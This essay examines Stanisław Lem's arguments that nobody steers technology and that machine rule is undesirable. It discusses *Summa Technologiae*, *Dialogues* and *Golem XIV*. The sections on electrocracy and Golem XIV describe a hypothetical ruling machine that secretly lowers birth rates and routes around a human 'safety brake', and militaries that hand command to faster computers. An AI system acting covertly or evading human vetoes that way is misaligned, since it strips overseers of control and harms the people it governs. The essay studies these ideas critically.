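# Stanisław Lem's skepticism about human control over technology

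## Why did Lem think that nobody steers technology?

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist and essayist, best known outside Poland for the novel *Solaris* (1961). He grew up in Lwów, then in Poland and now Lviv, Ukraine. His family was of Jewish descent and survived the German occupation on false papers, while he worked as a mechanic and welder. After the war he studied medicine in Kraków but deliberately skipped his final examinations because he feared being made a military doctor for life. He went on to write science fiction for four decades, along with essays and treatises on science, chance and the future. For about half a century he held that technology develops without anyone planning it, and faster than the morals and institutions that ought to govern it.

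Lem makes this claim most fully in *Summa Technologiae*, published in Polish in 1964. The title plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, and the book is a long, digressive treatise on where science might lead over centuries or millennia. Lem later wrote that it "sank without a trace". The first complete English translation, by the media scholar Joanna Zylinska, appeared in 2013 and was based on the revised edition of 1974. Lem wanted to know what kind of process produces inventions and whether people control it, and he had little interest in how particular inventions work.

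### A process without a designer

Lem took his vocabulary from cybernetics, the mid-20th-century science of control and feedback in machines, organisms and societies. Its central idea is the feedback loop, in which the effects of a system's actions return to it as a signal and change what it does next, as when a warm room makes a thermostat switch off the heating. Homeostasis is a system's ability to keep itself in balance while its surroundings change, as a body does when it holds its temperature in winter. Lem treats technology as an extension of homeostasis, a set of artificial organs that make people less dependent on weather, hunger and disease. Lee Billings, in Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), describes the resulting loop, in which each advance protects a society a little better and a better-protected society makes further advances.

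Lem calls this development technoevolution and compares it to biological evolution, which also has no overall designer. A new kind of machine, like a new species, starts small and clumsy and resembles what came before it. The first car looked like a coach with the shaft cut off, and it was slower than a horse. If the new form survives, it branches into specialised ones, as the car did into the bus, the truck, the fire engine and the tank. A form under threat often grows larger, and Lem compares the last zeppelins of the 1930s to the brontosaurus. He extends the comparison to fashion, likening chrome trim that does nothing for a car's engine to the plumage that does nothing for a peacock's digestion.

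Lem describes a circular process in which causes turn into effects and effects into causes, so one usually cannot tell how much the designer shaped a product and how much the buyer did. Engineers design machines and customers choose among them, but nobody directs both. Lem also borrows from a book by Pierre de Latil, who ranked systems by how much of themselves they can alter. A hammer can alter nothing about itself, a self-programming machine can alter its behaviour, and an evolving species can alter its organisation. Technical evolution ranks higher still, because it can also alter its building material and its program comes from within.

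Lem himself notes a limit to the analogy between technical and biological evolution. People cause technical evolution, and for now it does not run without them. They also have theory. Biological evolution can only work by trial and error, whereas an engineer who knows the right formula can skip the trial models. That difference bears on whether anyone could take control.

### Goals that split

Lem says that people's goals split, or that other goals, often worse ones, take their place. If people always got exactly what they aimed at and nothing more, he says, he would have no need to study technologies. In his words, "man hardly ever knows what he is actually doing". His deliberately extreme example is that by the 1960s people could destroy all life on Earth, which none of the discoverers of atomic energy had aimed at. Unintended results can also be good, as when men looking for the philosopher's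 stone invented porcelain.

In *Człowiek w fantomatycznym świecie (Według Summy Technologiae Stanisława Lema)*, Wojewoda (2018) reads the Polish text closely and takes Lem to mean that technologies open up possibilities nobody was seeking, more than they miss their intended targets. Her newer example is the internet, a universal library and meeting place that also became a market and a means of watching its users in detail. Konior's *Existential Technologies* adds an older example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which Protestants who saved money out of contempt for luxury helped to build up the capital on which consumer capitalism grew.

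The atomic bomb was partly the result of deliberate choices, though. The physicists who first studied the nucleus were not after a weapon, but the people who built the bomb were, and few projects have involved more planning. Still, nobody decided on the overall outcome, in which two armed blocs, each able to annihilate the other, lived side by side for years. Lem imagines describing that situation to a thinker of the 1930s, who would have predicted either total destruction or total disarmament, neither of which had happened.

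Lem thinks the growth of knowledge only partly solves the problem. As people learn more, conscious purpose plays a larger part and surprises become less frequent, but the remaining surprises can be almost apocalyptic in size. He gives no count of surprises and supports the claim more with reasoning than with evidence. He argues that the knowledge that removes small errors also gives people more power, so their remaining errors can do more damage. For example, he remarks that someone able to switch stars on and off could also wipe out inhabited planets.

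Experts do not see the surprises coming either. In 1948 P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist and one of the founders of operational research, expected nuclear weapons to stay in the kiloton range because no target would justify a bigger bomb. Two years earlier, the Austrian physicist Thirring had described the theory of the hydrogen bomb in print. In a note to the second chapter, Lem gives a reason why such misses recur. Technologies, unlike separate species, can interbreed (cybernetics with medicine, mathematics with biology), so the number of new ones depends on all those that already exist. Change speeds up and takes sudden turns. Wojewoda reports that Lem's interpreters see a similarity to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict a history shaped by discoveries not yet made.

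### Longer than a lifetime

Foresight becomes harder over longer periods. According to Lem, no single inventor conceived of farming and persuaded others to adopt it. The shift from gathering plants to settled agriculture took so many generations that to each one its technology seemed natural and unchanging. Nobody could intend the outcome because nobody lived long enough to notice the change. Lem thinks this is still partly true. Every great technology has effects on habits, ethics and social order that reach well beyond the people who introduced it, so nobody intends the direction in which it pushes humanity, and that direction is hard even to recognise.

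Lem agrees that modern change is fast, and in his first chapter he worries about its effects. When children no longer repeat their parents' lives, the old have little to teach them, and the customs that used to keep behaviour in balance have no time to form. Devices now change within a few years, but the moral and political consequences still take longer than a lifetime to show, and the experience that might have helped people judge them is out of date.

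Lem also thought that nobody decided to start industrial technology. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had compared its take-off to a long run of sixes at dice. Enough discoveries have to follow one another closely to set off a chain reaction, and this happened first in the West by chance. Lem found this too simple, because some social orders stifle invention and others allow it. European and Japanese feudalism were alike in most respects, but only European feudalism gave way to an industrial capitalism of its own making. He thought the take-off required two series of events to coincide, one producing a social structure loose enough to allow inventions and the other producing individuals with a taste for making them. On either account, nobody chose the result. But Lem says only that civilization was part of no one's plan "at least until the end of the nineteenth century", which leaves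 the twentieth open.

### The information barrier

Lem's boldest claim is that a civilization does what it must rather than what it wants. He says that civilizations have had no choice comparable to a person's choice to change jobs. His example is the information barrier, the point at which science can no longer grow fast enough to handle the information it must process.

Lem treated science as a channel through which a civilization receives information about the world. Every channel has a limited capacity, and a civilization widens this one by adding scientists. But more scientists produce more information, which requires still more scientists. According to figures Lem took from historians of science such as Derek de Solla Price, the number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century. Nothing in nature keeps doubling for long. Science will stop growing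 this way when there are no more people to recruit, just as a colony of bacteria stops growing when it runs out of food.

The number of discoveries per scientist falls long before that. Lem says that the number of scientists doubles every 10 years and the number of discoveries every 30. After 30 years there are 8 times as many scientists but only twice as many discoveries, or a quarter as many per scientist. After 60 years there are 64 times as many scientists and 4 times as many discoveries, or a sixteenth as many per scientist. Each doubling of discoveries therefore requires eight times as many scientists, which a society can sustain only until the number of scientists can grow no faster than the population.

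Lem's dates are less reliable than the mechanism he describes. Growth has a ceiling whatever the date, but he makes it look closer than his own numbers allow. He writes that at the current pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Fifty years is five doublings, a factor of 32, so roughly one person in 32 would already have to be a scientist, and the true share was far smaller. Elsewhere he predicts that the growth curve will bend in thirty to seventy years.

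Lem imagines a sceptic who objects that planners could send the scarce researchers where they are most useful, and that science has always neglected something. Lem first replies that there are two kinds of neglect. Nobody studied penicillin's effect on bacteria before its discovery because nobody knew there was anything to study. Past the barrier, people will know which research is within reach but will leave it undone because there are too few researchers.

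His second reply is that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful. The study of fungi was among the most useless branches of botany until the discovery of penicillin. He compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes. Someone who buys every ticket wins every prize, but someone who buys half may win none. The arithmetic is effectively wrong, because half the tickets, picked at random, would almost certainly hold close to five hundred prizes. The comparison works only if the prizes are clustered, so that dropping one field means losing many discoveries and everything that would have followed from them. Lem probably believed something like that, since he insists that one cannot starve physics without harming chemistry and medicine.

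Lem thought that research planning could only move the shortage of researchers from one field to another. Science keeps branching into new disciplines after the supply of researchers has stopped keeping pace, so a planner can staff one field only by taking people from another, and the total remains insufficient. He also thought that early choices become harder to reverse over time, until a decision to abandon a field affects the whole of life centuries later. A society in that position might have to restrict births or the choice of profession.

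Lem's second reason for haste is energy. If coal and oil had run out around 1900, he argues, nobody would have had the power or the laboratories to develop atomic energy by 1950. A civilization has to learn to use its next energy source before the current one runs out.

So Lem thought people would develop cybernetics because their stage of development required it, and because he saw no other way past the barrier. Billings, in Nautilus, points out the paradox that humans must hand over their agency to more powerful minds to keep control of their fate. He also says Lem predicted a collapse from which civilization might never fully recover, which overstates Lem's claim. Lem does describe a developmental crisis, but he denies that he is predicting the fall of civilization. He expects growth to level off, and centuries of ups and downs could follow.

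That concession weakens Lem's claim of necessity. He describes the crisis as a game against nature with three outcomes. A civilization can win by automating the discovery of knowledge, draw by sealing itself inside an artificial world, or lose and shrink its science to a few specialities. He calls the last outcome a defeat, but a society could live with it. The necessity holds only for a civilization that insists on growing at the old rate, and Lem never quite shows that every civilization must insist on this.

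### The morals that judge the machine

Lem argues that technology shapes the people who judge its use, including their views on morality. He therefore says that we can't keep separating technology, which provides the means, from people, who are responsible for using them, at least not for long. This is his answer to the familiar view that technology is only a tool, so that if it does harm, the users are to blame and the remedy is for them to choose better. Lem begins by stating that view himself and seems to hold it for about a page.

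Part of this influence passes through social systems, which rest on technology, but Lem thinks part of it is direct. People judge an act largely by whether anyone can undo it, and technology can change that. If doctors could bring back the dead, killing would still be wrong, but it would be about as serious as slapping someone in anger. Lem concludes that no moral code is independent of history. He says the Sumerians' morals are still fairly close to ours, but those of the Levallois people of the Old Stone Age would terrify us.

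Steering technology requires a fixed idea of where to go, but if technology changes people's standards, that idea changes along the way. Lem's example is weaker evidence for this than he wants. Although the facts have changed in the world where the dead return, people there still apply the same rule, that harm is worse when nobody can reverse it. To show that technology alters the standard, Lem would need a case in which the rule itself changes, and he admits that the technologies he has in mind, those that would rework personality, did not yet exist.

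Konior takes the point further than Lem does. She contrasts *Summa* with William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a popular case for acting now on behalf of distant generations. In her view, MacAskill's book assumes that people can already tell good long-run outcomes from bad. She writes that humans move alongside technology like moles in the dark. Lem is a little less pessimistic, since he says that intention plays a growing part. But she is right that he excuses nobody. In a passage she translates, he says that one cannot make discoveries and avoid responsibility for their consequences. Unlike biological evolution, which destroyed its failures without being accountable for them, people who understand what they are doing are responsible for the results.

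### Unplanned and uncontrollable

None of this made him an enemy of technology. He sets out the case against it (atomic energy and space travel came too early, medicine without birth control crowds the planet, mass media produce junk) but declines to endorse it, because it treats technical development as a wrong turning. Although the individual inventions seem like strokes of luck, the overall path from mechanics through heat to electricity looks probable and typical to him, and after centuries some of its effects were bound to be harmful. He concludes that the era before regulation is coming to an end. He puts little faith in humanist assurances that things will turn out well, and writes, "The only way to deal with technology is with another technology."

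Lem thought a civilization could begin to choose its path, but only once food, clothing, transport, health and the distribution of goods stopped being problems and became "invisible, like air". People would then have to decide what to do next, and he expected a paradise of pure consumption to rot quickly. Their freedom would also stay relative, because each level brings a new choice among a limited number of options, and no level brings omnipotence. Billings, in Nautilus, thinks Lem was if anything too hopeful, because he trusted humans to always strive for what is beautiful and possible when they might settle for what is convenient.

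Could such a civilization simply refuse a technology? The fifth chapter of *Summa* has a section called "On Restraint", but it recommends intellectual restraint. Lem wants to avoid both bottomless philosophical questions and glib science fiction, and he doesn't discuss limits on machines there. Elsewhere, his views on such limits point in two directions. He has little patience with the idea of halting automation so that workers will not feel superfluous. To fight for freedom over centuries and then use it to preserve drudgery would be "a peculiar kind of freedom".

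On population he argues the opposite. The physicist Freeman Dyson had suggested that growing civilizations would eventually build a shell around their sun, with room for trillions of inhabitants. In a long note Lem answers that people's ability to multiply without end does not mean that they should. The shell would only postpone the need to regulate births by a few thousand years, and its inhabitants would give up the sky, the landscape and most of their freedom to travel. He adds that progress has already abolished some freedoms, including that of cannibals to eat as they please. Lem thus thinks that a civilization could build the shell but should decide against it in good time, which makes no sense if civilizations can only act as they must.

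Lem qualifies the claim further when he discusses speed. Once technoevolution has begun, he writes, people can without doubt speed it up or slow it down. The United States had set aside twenty billion dollars to land on the Moon around 1969. Waiting another twenty years would have made the landing far cheaper, but ten times the money would not have produced one in six months. So technology has a top speed, and below it governments have real control over the pace. They also have some control over direction. Lem complains that rocketry and atomic physics were drawing experts away from other fields. He blames politics for this imbalance and thinks a united humanity could reverse it.

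A process that nobody planned can therefore still respond to deliberate pushes, as Lem's own examples show. But his argument does count against steering toward a chosen destination, because the goals split along the way, the results arrive after the people who wanted them have died, and the standard for judging them may have changed. Regulation is less demanding, since it needs a regulator, some part of the system, human or machine, that detects when things drift out of balance and corrects them.

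## Why did he doubt that planners or machines could do the steering?

Lem knew one kind of regulator, the planning office, at first hand. Poland had a centrally planned economy when he applied cybernetics to whole societies in *Dialogues* (1957) and asked why they swing from one crisis to the next. The book has eight conversations between the sage Philonous and his pupil Hylas, whose names Lem borrowed from the philosopher George Berkeley. The seventh and longest conversation deals with the economy.

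### Corrections that come too late

Lem's argument starts from the fact that a correction always arrives some time after the disturbance it responds to. His example is an autopilot that steers against the wind. In a steady wind, the plane strays a little and returns to its course. But if the wind keeps changing sides and the autopilot lags by half a cycle, each correction arrives after the wind has turned, so it pushes the plane the same way as the wind. The plane swings from side to side even though nothing in the autopilot is broken.

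Societies take months or years to react, while electronic networks take thousandths of a second. In a market economy, producers expand while goods sell well and notice too late that they have made too many. They then dismiss workers, who buy less, and the slump deepens. Governments can soften these swings with planned public spending, as the economist John Maynard Keynes advised, but Lem thought they could not eliminate them.

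Central planning was supposed to do that, but Lem argued that it creates its own delay. News of a shortage has to travel from the edge of the system to the centre, and the order has to travel back. Decisions also tend to move up to the centre until it has more than it can process. It then adds offices, and every message has to pass through those too. Lem compares the result to an animal that must consciously control its heartbeat, blood pressure and breathing and has no attention left for anything else.

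Planners face another difficulty that an autopilot does not. The laws that govern planets stay the same, but people remember the last crisis and may respond differently to the next one, so forecasts of a society hold only over short periods. An unstable society also doesn't have to collapse, because its rulers can hold it together by force, sometimes for a long time.

For the second edition of *Dialogues*, Lem left the original text unchanged and added essays. According to Penguin Random House's page for the English translation, one of them amends his earlier account of how social regulation goes wrong by adding the behaviour of managers. When a plan requires more than the factories can deliver, managers can fulfil only part of it, and personal connections determine which part. Managers who are officially partners become rivals, in a competition that the planners did not foresee and the law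 does not allow. The central authority loses sight of the real state of the economy but continues to steer it.

In a comment that appears in Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, made forty-six years after he wrote the book, Lem said it had dealt with the collapse of the communist command economy, among other things. That seems fair, since he had described the mechanism decades before the collapse. His forecast for capitalism was less accurate. Philonous predicts that within twenty years at most, automation will reach a critical stage, at which machines have replaced the workers whose wages buy the goods. In the later comment, Lem still counts unemployment from automation as an accurate prediction, but he puts its serious phase another forty years away.

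In 1957 Lem still believed that a society could be well designed. He objected to long feedback loops and expected science to find shorter ones. Okołowski (2011) points out in *Państwo prawa w ujęciu Stanisława Lema* that the last dialogue sketches an "optimal" social system, which Lem called democracy, and finds it strikingly close to Immanuel Kant's idea of a state under the rule of law. Lem later spoke of the "almost limitless cognitive optimism" that cybernetics had given him.

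Even so, Philonous warns in the sixth dialogue that people have already lost control of one machine they built. The division of labour and industrial production began to develop independently of human control, and in some periods people revered the resulting machine, the state, almost as a god. He concludes that people must never give up control of what they make, or trust any invention or social order to bring a golden age by itself. In *Summa*, Lem considers an invention that would run the social order.

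### The black box

In the chapter of *Summa* on "intelectronics", his word for the technology of thinking machines, Lem asks how anyone can build a machine cleverer than its builder. If engineers specify in advance everything the machine is to do, they have already limited its intelligence. Lem took the idea of an intelligence amplifier from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and he thought engineers might have to build one without a theory of how it works. This would be a black box, a device whose inputs and outputs are known but whose inner workings nobody understands, not even its designer.

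Lem insists that using a black box, a device whose workings nobody understands, is less strange than it sounds. A man who jumps over a ditch solves a hard problem in mechanics, yet he couldn't write down a single equation for it. Experimenters had fed powdered iron to a colony of ciliates, which are single-celled animals, and then influenced their movements with a magnet, though nobody could have drawn a construction diagram of even one ciliate. Society as a whole used to understand all its devices, because somebody knew how each one worked, but this is no longer true once it uses black boxes.

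Conventional engineers work from an algorithm, a procedure that specifies every step in advance, and anyone who has it can foresee the later stages of the process. Lem says that brains and societies have no algorithm in this sense. Their behavior has causes, like everything else, but an algorithm must give the same result each time, and a society may act differently when the same situation recurs. A machine able to regulate a society would also lack an algorithm, since only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system. Engineers can't solve the problem by building a simpler machine, because although it would be easier to understand, it couldn't regulate a society.

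### Stafford Beer's steel mill

Lem's first case is a proposal by Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics whom Lem mistook for an American. Beer wanted to give a steel mill a "brain" that would keep production steady through any change in the demand for steel or the supply of workers, ore or coal. After every disturbance, the mill would reorganise itself to regain its balance. He had modelled it on a living organism, whose only measure of success is survival. Some experts objected that the design lacked "religion". Might the mill devour its competitors, as a predator would? If new materials made steel superfluous, should it turn itself into a plastics factory, and would it do so for profit or for usefulness?

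Beer answered that a board of private owners sits above the brain and settles moral questions, while the brain carries out their decisions in the best way. Lem thinks this only seems to take those questions away from the machine. Running the mill efficiently will sometimes require dismissals or lower wages, and the machine will order them routinely. Sooner or later it will also be able to bankrupt a competitor. If it needs a human manager's approval every time, it no longer regulates itself, which was the reason for building it. If it acts alone, a mill that performs its task too well may ruin all its rivals and damage the country's economy.

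Lem argues that if the designers wrote protection for workers into the program, the result would be a different machine and a less efficient producer. The harm may also move elsewhere, because a mill that has to obey labour law may press harder on rival firms or on steelmakers abroad. The machine cannot warn anyone, since nothing in it registers when it is doing harm or to whom. Lem admits that human managers often don't know the distant effects of their decisions either, but people can at least question them along the way.

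Firms run by people also dismiss workers and ruin their rivals, which is why states have labour law and competition law. Lem next considers the natural remedy, a higher authority.

### Electrocracy

Lem places another black box, the economic ruler, above the machines that run individual firms. It must make them respect labour law, deal fairly with competitors and reduce unemployment. Lem calls rule by such a machine regulator electrocracy. The ruler learns from its mistakes, but those mistakes are national crises that make millions of people miserable. Its instructions may also conflict, for example if it has to automate production and cut unemployment while nobody pays to retrain displaced workers. It will always act on partial knowledge, however much it learns.

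Lem's main example concerns the birth rate. Suppose the economy has reached a balance after many crises, but the forecasting part of the ruling machine detects a threat to it. The population is growing faster than the means to satisfy its needs, so the standard of living will start to fall, perhaps next year or perhaps in thirty years. The machine has received a report on a chemical that does no harm to health but, taken regularly, reduces the days on which women can conceive from more than a hundred a year to only a few. It decides to put tiny doses in the country's drinking water. The measure has to remain secret, because people who knew about it would drink from rivers and wells.

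Lem calls government by such hidden measures cryptocracy, and he lets the designers guard against it. The program requires the machine to publish every change before making it, and a human advisory body can pull a "safety brake". The advisers stop the plan for the drinking water. But few cases will be this clear, and the advisers mostly won't know whether to use the brake. If they use it too often, the machine no longer regulates anything and society falls into chaos.

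It is also unclear whose interests the advisers would represent. Lem says that in the United States President Kennedy had played the part of the box when he proposed free health care and pensions, and that Congress had pulled the brake. (In 1965, a year after *Summa* appeared, Congress did create Medicare, a public health insurance scheme for older Americans.)

After several refusals, the machine tries less direct methods, such as encouraging late marriage or making small families financially attractive. If that fails, births may be reduced in a more roundabout way. For example, a medicine against tooth decay might cause a genetic mutation that is harmless alone but lowers fertility in combination with a second mutation, caused by a medicine that has already cured baldness among the country's men. The machine detects that births fall as use of the tooth medicine rises, and it reports this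 to the advisers. They test the medicine on animals and see no effect on fertility, because the animals haven't taken the baldness medicine. The machine then promotes the tooth medicine in every way it can. Over time both mutations spread through the population, occur together more often, and bring the birth rate down.

The machine has deceived nobody, since it has no information about genes or how the two medicines interact. It has only found a correlation that helps keep the economy in balance. Lem writes that it "will not know itself what exactly it is doing". After a hundred years of such corrections, people might discover that every sixth child has a short tail, or that average intelligence has fallen because clever people are harder to regulate. No designer could have listed all such outcomes in advance and forbidden them.

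Lem admits that the example is crude but points to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for years before anyone connected it with severe birth defects. But the story has a gap. The machine can find the correlation only if some people who take the tooth medicine are already having fewer children. The advisers learn of this but give more weight to an animal experiment. More careful advisers would have looked at those families and asked what else they were taking.

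### Why Lem rejected machine rule

Lem gives three reasons why a black box fails as the regulator of a society. First, a regulator that has to preserve an existing system can choose only among the states that system allows. Evolution can produce a large animal or an agile one, but it cannot make a whale as agile as a flea. If some features, such as private ownership, are untouchable, the choice shrinks further, until force may be the only way to keep the society stable. Lem compares such a society to a collapsing building held together by iron clamps. All his examples are capitalist, but the reasoning applies equally to Poland, where one-party rule was the untouchable feature.

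His second reason is that an efficient regulator gives each part of the system only the information it needs to function. This works for machines and cells, but people want to know what is happening to the whole. Designing a new society around the regulator would not help for long. The two would have the same goals at first, but a society's goals change, and the regulator might then maintain a balance that nobody wants any more.

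The third reason is that societies have far more freedom to change than living organisms do. They can replace their whole economic system or choose between exploring space and re-engineering the human body. A machine that keeps one system stable is the wrong tool for deciding whether a society should abandon that system.

Lem writes that, in principle, one can regulate any complex system, and a society could give "cybernetic rulers" limited powers in particular fields. He calls machine rule over society as a whole "possible yet undesirable", because people wish to choose their own goals. His conclusion is therefore partly a value judgement, and someone who would trade a say in public affairs for a secure income could reject it. Lem would let machines model a society so that researchers can test measures on the model first, but the decision and the plan of action "should always remain in human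 hands".

Lem hoped that machines would carry science past the information barrier by discovering more than people can, but he still wanted the public to decide what to do with the discoveries. These aims are hard to reconcile, and he doesn't explain how people would judge a plan that rests on results they can't follow.

### Harm without a revolt

Lem rejected the fear that thinking machines would rise against their makers. He called it an old satanic myth and thought it came from imagining machines as people. He believed no amplifier of intelligence would turn into an "Electronic Antichrist". He allowed that machines might develop a kind of personality beyond some threshold of complexity, but it would resemble a human one as little as a human body resembles a fusion cell. He expected dangers that nobody could yet imagine. In the birth-rate example, a machine with no wishes causes harm by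 doing its job.

Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, read Lem's comic stories about the robot inventors Trurl and Klapaucius, collected in *The Cyberiad*, as warnings. In one story, Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter n. When ordered to do nothing, it starts to empty the universe, which fits the argument of *Summa*. In another, a huge thinking machine insists that two and two make seven, takes offence when Trurl insults it, and chases him across the country. This is the kind of revolt Lem dismissed, and he plays it as farce. Krzanowski and Polak conclude that a sufficiently complex system will always escape human control, a stronger claim than Lem made in *Summa*.

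People may also hand over control because machines are faster. Lem had already noticed this in *Dialogues*, where Philonous mocks the popular picture of the automatic factory as a bright hall with palm trees and a man in a white coat at the control panel. In a chemical plant where the useful substances exist for a fraction of a second in burning gas, a human operator would react too slowly to be of any use.

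In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem applied the same argument to war. The book collects introductions to works that do not exist. One introduction, by a fictional Irving T. Creve, tells how the American military came to build a supercomputer called Golem XIV. At first people make the strategic decisions, while computers pass on messages and process data. Over the years, people leave more decisions to the machines. Creve finds this natural during an arms race, but it continues during détente because the freeze on hydrogen bombs frees money that the Pentagon does not want to lose. The computers surpass people only in speed, but that is enough to justify the handover, since in a defence system "man is an element that delays the appropriate reactions".

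In *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata*, an article in the Polish weekly *Polityka*, the journalist Orliński (2026) treats this as one of Lem's few serious forecasts. He complains that researchers who warn that AI could kill everyone avoid saying how, and argues that Lem described it long ago. On a modern battlefield, seconds decide the outcome. A computer that must wait for a commander to consider its advice and give the order loses to one that gives the order itself, so the army removes the commander as an unnecessary intermediary. Orliński also likes the timing, since Creve's introduction is dated 2027.

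The preface explains how people could lose command through a series of sensible decisions to save time, without any machine wanting it. It is less useful for explaining how a machine would kill everyone, because Golem XIV, which the army commissioned as a commander, ends up lecturing to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Questioning the machine and stopping it

Lem's case against electrocracy depends on the claim that nobody can question a black box, and he is inconsistent about it. When he introduces the idea, he says the designer will not know how the box works, mainly because the designer does not need to. A few pages later, when the box is in charge of the economy, he says nobody can know.

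Questioning a regulator can reveal its aims, but someone has to study the world to learn what its measures will do. If the first version is right, Lem's advisers could have sent engineers to examine the machine. The engineers might have found that it was promoting a tooth medicine to lower the birth rate, which is a good reason to stop it. They could not have learned about the two mutations that way, because the machine had no information about them.

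The other doubtful premise is that human control must be either too rare to prevent harm or so frequent that it paralyses the machine. This would follow if every intervention were equally disruptive. But a new medicine can wait some years for human trials with little harm to the economy, whereas a steel mill that waits a week for coal stands idle. The advisers could, as a rule, delay slow and irreversible measures and leave quick, reversible ones to the machine. Lem would reply that a machine blocked from taking one measure finds another way to the same result, and that nobody can list in advance every measure that might turn out to be irreversible. That is a real difficulty, but it calls for better sorting of decisions, while Lem treats it as a reason to give up on human control. His dilemma is much harder to escape in the war that Creve describes, where a decision may be irreversible and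 there is still no time to check it.

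## What did he think was wrong with the people in charge?

Lem wanted people, not machines, to decide where a society should go, but he did not have a high opinion of people. His pessimism, as readers tend to call it, combines three separate claims: that humans are aggressive and will use whatever they know, that the human mind is an accidental and limited product of evolution, and that inherited moral codes are losing their force. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others, since a peaceful species could still lack the intelligence to run a planet.

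### Using what they know

The claim about aggression comes from "Dilemmas", the first chapter of *Summa*, where Lem writes that people have not grown in any way so far, but their ability to do good and evil to one another has. He therefore remarks that an engineer able to switch stars on and off could also wipe out inhabited planets. Given enough engineers and enough time, one of them will probably do it, even without being vicious.

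A few lines later Lem says that man knows more about his dangerous tendencies than he did a century ago and will know still more a century from now. He adds, "Then he will make use of it." In her introduction to the English edition, Zylinska finds this ominous and takes it to mean that people will put their knowledge to every use, including harmful ones. But Lem is referring to people's knowledge of their own dangerous tendencies, and he has just said that only technology can deal with technology. He may equally be predicting that people will use this knowledge to treat those tendencies, a possibility he explores in his novels.

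Zylinska separates this pessimism from the religious doctrine of original sin, which holds that people have an inborn fault that inclines them to evil. Lem, she argues, judges by the historical record. She calls his reasoning an argument by subtraction, in which people will do harm with what they know because nothing in them or in the world stops them. Laws and moral codes can restrain them, but these usually arrive after the science. The Polish philosopher Kobiela (2022) gives a different account in *Betryzacja i etykosfera*, in which Lem traced the inclination to do harm to how the human species came into being, an idea close to a biological form of original sin.

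Lem's work offers some support for both explanations. The example of the star engineer doesn't depend on inborn vice, whereas the novel *Return from the Stars* locates aggression in the brain. The difference matters in practice because people can build missing barriers, but an inborn drive needs treatment or permanent restraint. Kobiela adds that Lem's pessimism was never total, since some of his stories, such as "Rozprawa", about the space pilot Pirx, are more hopeful.

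In *Observation on the Spot*, the fictional philosopher Xirax argues that the world is unfair to living things even when nobody means any harm. In an impartial world, he says, creating would be as easy as destroying, and reviving as easy as killing, but in the actual world destroying and killing are easier. In an interview that Kobiela quotes, Lem said that if he agreed with all of this, he would have argued it himself instead of inventing a character to do it, though he was willing to defend a simplified version.

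Scholars connect these views with the German occupation of Lwów, which Lem survived in hiding. Gajewska (2017) links his fiction to that past in *Zagłada i gwiazdy*. Lem wrote in 1980 that he would like to wake up and find that everything since his school-leaving exams, from the concentration camps to the atomic debates, had been a nightmare. He would then feel ashamed, he wrote, of having thought humanity so murderous.

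### The balance of fear

The nuclear standoff counts against the simplest version of Lem's claim, that people use whatever they know, because two hostile blocs had hydrogen bombs and did not use them on each other. When Lem wrote "Dilemmas", the "balance of fear" had lasted more than fifteen years, three times as long as it had taken to build the first atomic bombs, without the annihilation or disarmament that his thinker of the 1930s would have predicted. He compares the world to a sick man who believes he will either recover soon or die soon, and who never considers that he might go on moaning, with ups and downs, into old age. Lem uses the example against forecasters who expect history to have an ending, as novels do.

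The argument by subtraction is easier to defend, since its only claim is that people use their knowledge when nothing stops them. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, when nobody could answer in kind. It then held a monopoly for four years without using another in war. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain that, so something else restrained the people who had the weapon, at least for a while.

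Lem didn't think the balance was stable. He described East and West as a feedback system that mostly amplifies its own disturbances and only weakly damps them, so it swings between crisis and détente. New weapons might make war more destructive but less likely, or the reverse. He even thought military technology was making the idea of global antagonism obsolete, though he admitted he didn't know what would follow. He offered as a model a novel by Olaf Stapledon in which Martian viruses fight humanity for centuries. Neither side wins, and the viruses mutate and enter the human genotype, producing a new human species.

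Fifteen years is too short to settle much. If the risk of nuclear war were one per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for fifteen years would be about 86 per cent, and the chance of avoiding it for the sixty-two years since *Summa* appeared would be a little better than even. The long peace therefore refutes the belief that war was certain and near, but not the belief that war is likely in the end, which is very hard to test.

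### A mind that nobody designed

In the last chapter of *Summa*, "A Lampoon of Evolution", Lem compares evolution to Robinson Crusoe on an empty planet, without tools, help or foresight, though he reminds the reader that he is personifying a process that had no goal. Evolution could only build on what was already there. It produced a human mind that handles about twenty-five bits of information a second, while a bacterium making proteins produces at least a thousand. The comparison is unfair, because it sets a person's conscious thought against a cell's chemistry, and human cells do chemistry too. Still, the part of a person that makes decisions can handle only a little information at a time.

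Some of the rudest remarks in the chapter come from a speaker Lem introduces to argue for redesigning the species. He complains that the muscles that grew across the pelvis to support the entrails obstruct childbirth, that upright posture causes varicose veins, and that germs settle where the throat bends at a right angle. He also blames the myth of original sin partly on anatomy, saying that people came to think of sex as unclean because the sexual organs lie next to the excretory ones.

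Speaking for himself, Lem answers the advocate that all human culture, including its most abstract theories, grew out of the human body, and that accepting a robot with a perfect crystal brain as man's successor would be collective suicide. The advocate replies that he never wanted robots, and later admits that deep down he shares the objection. He argues for the change because he thinks it is coming anyway and hopes it may turn out well. Lem says the case deserves consideration, even if people reject it. He judges evolution less harshly than the advocate does. He thinks it probably made the best possible use of its materials, and that science has since given people a freedom of action that their biology did not.

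The machine in Lem's *Golem XIV* is much harsher. In its inaugural lecture, "About Man Threefold", Golem tells an audience in Massachusetts that intelligence is not an addition to what animals have. Animals inherit instructions for nearly everything they must do. Humans lost many of those instructions and had to work out for themselves, at their own risk, how to live. They had "more freedom than Intelligence", and they filled the gap with cultures, which told them what to do. This resembles the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen's view of man as an animal defined by what it lacks. Sobota (2022), in *Stanisława Lema wizja człowieka przyszłości*, classes Lem's view of humanity as "deficiency anthropology".

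Golem also demotes living bodies in general, treating them as disposable armour for the genetic code, which is what evolution preserves. The code copies itself almost perfectly, and the small errors gave rise to the whole tree of species. By Golem's standards, evolution then declined, since an alga lives directly on sunlight, while an eagle lives on mice that live on plants.

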